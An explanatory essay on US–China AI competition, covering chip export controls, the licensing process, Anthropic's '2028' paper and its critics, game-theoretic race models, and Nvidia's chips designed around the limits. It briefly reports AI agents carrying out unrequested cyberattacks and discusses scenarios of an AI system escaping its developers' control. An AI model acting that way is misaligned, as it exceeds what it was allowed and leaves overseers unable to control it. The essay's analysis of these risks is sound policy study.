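# US–China competition over advanced AI: export controls, the rule of law and who should lead

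## What the two countries are competing over and how export controls work

The United States and China are competing to build and deploy the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies do most of the building, but both governments regard the technology as a source of military and economic power. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to slow China by restricting what it can buy, especially the specialised chips that AI requires. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the restrictions now also cover chipmaking machines, chips rented through cloud services and, since 2026, foreign access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. People disagree about whether these controls work, how far law restrains each government, and whether it matters to anyone else which country leads.

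### Models and the chips behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which together turn an input (a question, say, or a page of code) into an output. To train a model, the developer feeds it text and other data in small pieces, or tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a program keeps adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. An imagined model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data would then need

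6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A good AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. One such chip would take around 9,500 years; 100,000 of them working in parallel would take about five weeks. (Many real models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the bill. Failed experiments and later rounds of training raise it again.)

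Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token. That is little for a single token, but an answer can take thousands of tokens and an AI agent that works for hours can take millions, so a popular model needs many chips long after training ends. Compute is the usual word for the processing power used to train and run models.

Making the chips involves companies in several countries. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them by printing circuits onto discs of silicon. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts ASML's revenue from EUV machines at €11.6 billion in 2025, or 48% of its revenue from all machines.

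An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. It holds the model's weights, which the processor has to fetch repeatedly as it produces tokens. Without fast memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, dominate the HBM market. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) put Samsung's share of HBM revenue at 33% in the second quarter of 2026, still behind SK hynix, so together the two took more than two thirds.

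China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes them without EUV machines, which the Dutch government bars ASML from selling to China. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Because Washington keeps the best foreign chips out of that market, the figure is weak evidence of the quality of Chinese chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that favours strict controls, says in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that memory, packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) and the processors themselves will decide whether China catches up. The group sees little direct American leverage over China's progress in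 memory and packaging, and wants Congress to concentrate on processor manufacturing.

The leading American developers of AI models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Meta and xAI also develop them. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance. As of late 2026, American companies have the strongest publicly available models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they lead among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

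### What "leading" can mean

That verdict is about who has the best model, which is what most people mean by a lead measured in months. But a country can also lead by having the most compute. With more compute, its researchers can run more experiments and it can run more copies of a model at once, so a country with a slightly weaker model and far more chips might get more out of AI than its rival.

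A country can also lead in use, when more of the world's people and companies rely on its models. The US position looks less secure by this measure. FDD Action puts the Chinese share of the world's AI token use at about 1% in 2025 and about 30% in 2026. The group wants Congress to act, which gives it a reason to quote alarming numbers. The share is also hard to measure, because nobody can fully count the tokens that companies generate with open-weight models on their own machines, and a token of idle chat counts as much as a token used for chip design. Still, such a large change is hard to explain by measurement problems alone.

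Of these three things, export controls affect compute directly and the quality of China's models only through compute. They may also hinder the wide use of American technology, because foreign customers who cannot count on American chips have a reason to look elsewhere. In a November 2026 statement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces most export controls, called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" (BIS, 2026). (Super intelligence has been the government's official term for AI since September 2026.) The bureau promised both to promote the adoption of American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from those who would use it against American security, but every decision about a chip sale gives up some of one aim for some of the other.

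### One shipment through the licensing process

An export control is a legal rule against sending goods, software or technology to certain places or people without a government licence. The American controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the act empowers the president to regulate exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations.

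A Californian company might design an AI chip faster than Nvidia's H200, have TSMC manufacture it, and want to ship 2,000 of the chips directly from Taiwan to a cloud provider in Shanghai. The chips would never enter the United States. BIS's *About Licensing* lists the questions the company must answer in order, starting with whether American rules apply to the chips at all.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, US export controls cover everything inside the United States and everything of American origin wherever it is. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value (10% for a few embargoed countries, not including China). The foreign-direct product rule extends the controls much further for AI chips. It applies to a chip that is the direct product of certain American technology or software, and to a chip made in a factory that is itself the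 product of such technology or has any essential equipment that is, including testing equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere, including TSMC's, depend on American tools, so the rule would cover a chip made there even if a Taiwanese firm had designed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 while repealing most of an earlier scheme for licensing chips around the globe.

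Washington has left more of the control of chipmaking machines to its allies. Certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production fall under US rules if they contain any controlled American content, unless the exporting country has put the same machines on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

The Californian company next classifies its product. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled type of item a code, and advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. The thresholds for this code rest mainly on total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. The company then checks where the product is going. Most ordinary goods covered by the regulations can go to most places without a licence, but an AI chip of this class needs one if it is bound for China or for a Chinese company's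 subsidiary in another country.

The company also has to check who is buying. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations and people subject to additional licence requirements. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) traces the list to 1997, when it was used to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing are now far broader. Under BIS's test, officials need only reasonably believe that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, even if it has broken no export rule. A committee of officials from several departments decides. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the committee's procedures.

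Suppose the Shanghai buyer is not on the list, but a listed company owns 60% of it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending each listing to firms at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. For now, the buyer's ownership is a warning sign for the seller to look into, but does not by itself create a licence requirement.

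No exception fits the case, so the company applies for a licence. BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that gives no reasoned answer in time is treated as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days. The losing side can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president, with five days to file each appeal. The higher committee and the board each have 11 days to vote. These limits add up to 90 days, the maximum the regulation allows. A case can take much longer, because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, checks the buyer abroad or consults another government.

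Officials weigh the application under the review policy for the item. In a case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. The Congressional Research Service quotes lawyers who describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Since January 2026, the H200 and similar chips have qualified for case-by-case review. The imagined chip is faster than these, so the Californian company will most likely receive a letter saying that BIS intends to deny the licence. The letter must give the legal basis and, as far as national security permits, the reasons. The company then has 20 days to respond, and it can appeal once the denial is final. If BIS does grant a licence, it can revoke it without notice.

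The company could also export without shipping anything. If it employs a Chinese engineer in California on a temporary work visa and lets that engineer study controlled design documents, American law treats this as an export to China. This is a deemed export, the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, whether in a document or in conversation. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country the export is treated as going to. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* says that the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected status, such as refugees, and that universities and technology companies are typical applicants for deemed export licences. Information that its owner has published without restriction is also exempt, so a company may need a licence to show an employee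 something it could lawfully have posted on the internet.

### Rule of law and rule by law

Much of the argument over which country should lead in AI is about how far each government obeys its own law. Under the rule of law, public, general laws bind the government itself, and independent courts enforce them. Under rule by law, the government uses law as an instrument, but the law does not bind those at the top. A state that rules by law may have detailed statutes, busy courts and conscientious officials, and a company might notice little difference in everyday business. The difference appears when the company claims that an order from the country's leaders is illegal. Under the rule of law, a judge who agrees can strike the order down, and the government complies. Real states lie somewhere between the two, and so do the separate parts of one state. American export licensing has public rules,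 deadlines and a duty to give reasons. But appeals against a denial stay within the Commerce Department, and, as BIS points out in its notice on the suspended rule, the 2018 act frees the bureau from the usual duty to consult the public before it changes the rules.

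## The argument for an American lead in Anthropic's "2028" paper, and its critics

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026, is one of the fullest statements of the case for an American lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that it appeared while Donald Trump was in China and Congress was debating export controls. The paper's argument depends on several claims, and a reader might accept some but not others. For example, a reader might agree that powerful AI would be dangerous in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, yet doubt that tighter chip rules would produce a long lead, or that a long lead would make anyone safer.

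### From chips to a lead of two years

Anthropic first argues that powerful AI could strengthen repression. Authoritarian governments need people to watch and arrest other people, which has limited their reach, and AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Anthropic expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive, both in China and in the countries that buy them.

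Anthropic also expects AI to shift military power, and thinks a government could deploy a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software and combines them into attacks without human help. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners in April 2026. It argues that if a Chinese company had built the model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

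"2028" argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but lack compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. A common objection is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to find cleverer methods. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes experiments, which require compute, so the side with more chips also makes more of the discoveries. It expects this advantage to compound if models take over more of the research.

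Yet by Anthropic's own account the best American models were only "several months" ahead in May. It says Chinese companies have kept close by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones to acquire some of the same abilities. If Washington and its allies cut off both the chip access and the distillation, Anthropic thinks they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In July Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months and said it might have been 12 to 18 without distillation, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

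Anthropic shows no calculation behind its figure of 12 to 24 months. Its account of the past is also hard to test, because Anthropic can treat a small American lead as proof of loopholes and a large one as proof that controls work. Only a period of well-enforced controls could test that account.

Anthropic wants the US government to tighten and enforce the rules on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking machines, to make clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal and help companies share information about them, and to promote American AI abroad.

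Anthropic gives two reasons for wanting an American lead. First, the countries that build the most advanced systems will shape the rules and norms for everyone else, and it wants elected governments to do so. Second, it thinks a lead would help safety. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also expects talks with Beijing on AI safety to go best while the United States is far ahead. As evidence that Chinese companies take less care, Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. But this gives little idea of how companies in either country would behave if the American lead grew.

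### Two versions of 2028

In the first scenario, Congress and the administration have acted. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not get the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Every developer at the frontier is American. Public agencies and companies use the models to repair their software, which makes Chinese hacking harder. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, so more countries join its coalition, which extends the lead further. China's AI companies sell to a few autocracies.

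In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the rules. Chinese models trail by only a few months, but Chinese companies and the state adopt them faster. Hackers working for the Chinese army have gained access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the developing world with older Chinese chips and cheap models that are good enough for most customers. China can spare those chips because it meets domestic demand with American chips that are bought under licence, smuggled or rented.

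The harm in the bad scenario comes from how AI is used and distributed. China does not overtake the United States in it, though Anthropic mentions that possibility in its introduction. This makes the scenario more believable, but it also makes a lead of some months less important, since a country can be six months behind in models and still sell more data centres.

Some plausible futures fit neither scenario. China might catch up with its own chips, or an American company far in the lead might lose control of its system. The two governments might also agree to slow down, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing by September.

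### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much of the same case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, was plausible by 2027, and that still more capable systems would soon follow and decide the military balance. He concluded that the United States had to stay ahead and stop China from stealing its models. His best argument for a lead was that a country a year or two ahead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner now runs a fund that invests in AI.

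Amodei proposed a similar strategy in October 2024, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until its rivals preferred accepting the same bargain to competing. Three months later he published an early version of the two scenarios. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.

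In January 2026 Amodei still considered a slowdown in AI development impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. In July he and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). By September he was calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could take that time without losing its lead.

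Amodei's position on chips stayed the same. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea that a country can give up some of its lead to work on safety. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States has enough of a lead to do this, because it has about nine times as much compute as China, which matters more than being a few months ahead in research.

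Anthropic has money at stake. Chinese models compete with Claude, distillation copies what Anthropic sells, and a government that promotes American AI abroad would be promoting Claude too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the race it proposes to slow. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its commercial lead, for its mission. The company's financial interest is a good reason to check its numbers, especially its figures for the American lead and for what distillation costs it, but has little bearing on whether AI makes repression cheaper.

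### Ding's objections

Two weeks after the paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked it in his newsletter. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. (Ding is a churchgoer, and he likens the company's sense of a closing window to prophecies of the end times.)

Ding's most important objection is about the speed of adoption. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and they took decades to spread. Electricity transformed armed forces slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics, where few people expected a revolution. He sees early signs of the same friction in AI. Three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's poor work, and had to reorganise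 their jobs around managing it. A whole army or economy would need far longer to adapt.

The right policy depends on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. If that takes ten years or more, a two-year lead in 2028 is worth less. The long-term drawbacks of export controls also matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry and rearrange supply chains beyond the reach of American law.

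Ding also doubts that China would get more out of equally good models. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry. He does not accept that the world must choose between an American and a Chinese system. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been trained further to remove its censorship. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

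On Mythos, Ding concedes that Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities might oblige a company to share such a discovery with the government, though he thinks it unclear whom the rules cover. His remark about distillation is weaker. He doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is the right one to complain about copying. This is a fair comment on Anthropic but has no bearing on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation.

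In the best reply on the newsletter's page, a reader admired Ding's book but thought he had dismissed the chance that AI will improve enormously in a short time by helping to build its successors. Electric motors, by contrast, never helped design better ones. Amodei reported in September that AI had begun helping to build its successors, which makes the objection stronger than it was in May. Still, faster invention does not necessarily mean faster adoption. Adoption follows invention most closely in software. With access to Mythos Preview, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Ding's history is therefore probably a poor guide to hacking, though a good one to factories and armoured brigades.

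Ding is also a little unfair when he mocks the move to 2028. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with that forecast.

### How a lead could buy safety

Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and quotes *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that models an AI race mathematically, in support. But the sentence he quotes is about the number of competitors, and the model's results on the size of the lead support Anthropic's argument.

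Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

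Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team holds back as long as

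*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, which makes the probability of disaster 1 − Δ/*e*. If its lead is larger than *e*, it chooses complete safety. The lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so a team with a lead of 0.1 can choose 0.1 more safety than its rival and still tie.

| Lead (Δ) | Disaster at enmity 0.5 | Disaster at enmity 1 |
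|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 (wide) | 20% | 60% |

With a narrow lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.2 before the second team would benefit from cutting corners to overtake it. With a wide lead, the leader can raise it to 0.8. The model thus expresses algebraically Anthropic's premise that a wider lead leaves more room for safety.

However, the formula divides the lead by enmity, and export controls may raise both. Anthropic's scenarios leave out this possible rise in enmity. If new controls widened the lead from 0.1 to 0.15 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the probability of disaster would rise from 80% to 85%. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity for real countries, so the model cannot be used to determine whether a given chip rule helps.

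A second difficulty, which seems to me more serious for the paper's own policy, is that what matters is the lead over the *nearest* rival, whatever its nationality.

In Anthropic's good scenario, several companies share the frontier and all of them are American. China may be two years behind, but if OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, neither company can delay for long. More competitors also increase the risk of disaster. In a model of such a race, with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, the average probability of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five. A national lead provides extra time only if the country's companies can agree to use it. Amodei's September plan accordingly includes a step in which companies in democracies agree on limits, and he concedes that parts of it would need government support to be legal.

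The model also treats the race as a single choice with one winner, whereas Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. At levels in between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Under restraint, the leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond safety research, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up.

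Firms would accept a high risk of disaster. Suppose that risk is constant from year to year, profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the two firms together earn more from restraint only if the risk exceeds about 10% a year. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

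The two models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's model lets rivals respond to each other over time. Governments and companies can do this, so the newer result seems the better guide.

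This algebra doesn't cover how a large lead affects the country behind. If the finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also holds for states, a longer American lead could make American developers more careful and Chinese ones more reckless.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejected Amodei's proposed entente within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides would lose this one because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country builds it first would hand power to a machine.

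Tegmark would have countries develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning systems that people can control and that serve specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He thinks this could begin without a treaty, because the United States and China each regulate medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, and he expects each to have the same reason to regulate AI. They could harmonise their standards afterwards and press other countries to adopt them.

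How convincing this is depends on how likely developers are to solve the control problem with a year or two of extra work, and how likely an AI-powered dictatorship is to last for ever. Someone who expects the first and fears the second can reasonably prefer a race with a safety margin. One reader of Tegmark's post identified this comparison as the real disagreement. Tegmark's plan also depends on Beijing seeing the danger roughly as he does; otherwise China would have an interest in building AGI. Tools have also become harder to distinguish from something more since 2024. Companies now use agents that work for hours with little supervision, and a standard that permitted the useful ones and excluded the rest would be hard to write.

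Events have brought the two men's views closer together. Amodei now argues for slowing down for the same reason Tegmark does, that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them. But he still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and he still wants to deny China chips.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the more a country stands to win from a race to build advanced AI, the more dangerous the race becomes. People who want the United States to race usually assume that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all others. If they are right, China would have a strong motive to attack before it lost permanently. A system that powerful would also be catastrophic if it escaped its developers' control. If it stayed under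 control, the few people in charge of it could ignore American courts and elections.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, although advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. The table ranks the outcomes for the United States in each game from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The US races, China holds back | 4 | 3 |
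| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The US holds back, China races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for the United States whatever China does, whereas in a trust dilemma it is better only if China races. Each country in a trust dilemma would hold back if it were confident that the other would, so inspections and reliable information could be enough to prevent the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that racing raises the risks, brings less benefit than its advocates expect and makes the rival more likely to race.

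The right table depends on how large the danger is. In the game behind the *Falling Behind* experiment, a developer chooses between always-safe and always-unsafe work, and unsafe work carries some probability of losing everything. If that probability is below about 52%, both developers work unsafely. Above 92%, both work safely. Between those thresholds, both patterns are stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. The exact thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but Fudenberg and Koh found the same sequence of outcomes in a quite different model.

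This suggests the best reply to Katzke and Futerman, which is that a trust dilemma exists only if *both* governments believe the danger is large. If Chinese leaders think their engineers can control such a system, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and American restraint would give them the lead. Anthropic could add that it promised only an advantage in a continuing contest, not a decisive victory. But that defence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen. A Chinese general who read that comparison, and then read that Anthropic wants a two-year lead to keep growing, would have reason to fear what the United States could do as that lead grew.

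Anthropic thinks an American lead would help to secure an agreement with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual one. In his view, chip controls are useful in negotiations partly because the United States could relax them, whereas Anthropic wants to lock in the advantage they give. Ding worries that tighter controls could undermine cooperation just when the two countries might need devices on the chips to verify a deal.

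### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain an AI race without trust between rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which sold services to AI developers and the Pentagon. They argue that a state that feared a rival's bid for dominance could act before it succeeded, by spying on the project, corrupting its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. If both sides know this, neither can expect to complete such a bid, so neither has much reason to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

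They want governments to make the threat of sabotage more stable by stating in advance what would provoke it and by building data centres away from cities. They also want advanced chips kept from terrorists and rogue states, and more chips made in the United States. Competition would continue up to the point where one side seemed about to dominate.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection, because a rival can see a missile launch but not progress inside a data centre. Even the developer may not know how close it is to a dangerous ability. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress applies, since each side would have to rely on old information when deciding whether to attack. A government might strike too late, or start a war because it mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Destroying buildings also would not erase weights or ideas that a company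 had copied elsewhere.

Supporters can answer that delaying a rival by some months may be enough, and that AI companies employ thousands of people and have never been good at keeping secrets. But if the threat of sabotage is credible, it changes the value of the lead that Anthropic wants. A lead of a few months would carry little risk, but one that grew to two years and kept widening would come closer to the kind of superiority that rivals have promised to prevent by force.

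## US chip rules from October 2022 to the H200 decision of January 2026

Anthropic's plan for a longer American lead depends on keeping the best chips out of China, which the US government has tried to do since October 2022. US rules identify those chips by technical specifications, so companies know in advance what they can sell without a licence. Nvidia has used that knowledge to design successive chips that fall just below the limits.

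### October 2022 and the A800

In late August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China, according to WSGR's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on October 7. It required a licence for a chip that reached two limits at once, one on its calculation speed and one on the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Covington (2022) gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes a second. Thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and constantly pass results to one another, so chips with slow links spend part of their time waiting.

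The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later explained that models trained on such chips could help China design weapons, plan military operations and extend its surveillance.

The October rule also restricted the means of making advanced chips in China by requiring licences for certain chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended American control over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Americans also needed a licence to support the production of certain chips in China, even if they handled no American goods.

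Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within about a month, the company had a replacement for Chinese customers, the A800. According to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, it calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. About $400 million of sales in a single quarter were at stake. One analyst considered the slower links a significant downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips. But engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. DeepSeek did this with the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. The H100 was newer and much faster than the A100.

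### October 2023: a score for every chip

A year later the bureau closed this gap. It dropped the limit on data exchange, TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* reported, and gave priority to a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines this as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The score can therefore be calculated from a datasheet by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. That speed must exclude sparsity, as Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips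 some of the zeros in its data, and Nvidia's headline figures often include it, which doubles them. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Without sparsity, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

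The main limit is 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times as much and the H20 about half.

Customers could get around a limit on each chip's score by buying a larger number of weaker chips. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Below these limits, the rule created a lower band of data-centre chips that exporters could send to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. The band begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

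| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Data exchange (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |

Dropping the limit on data exchange was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both chips exceed the 4,800 performance threshold. American officials, however, said the density measure would cover them, according to Export Compliance Daily. The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* quotes an Nvidia filing that also lists the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Nvidia soon made a slightly slower version of that card for China.

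The H20 falls below even the lower band, missing the first test by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notification. It is also a better chip than its score suggests, because it reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, which matters most for running a finished model. The H20 is therefore good for running models, though weak for training them. Memory speed became more important as developers built models that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

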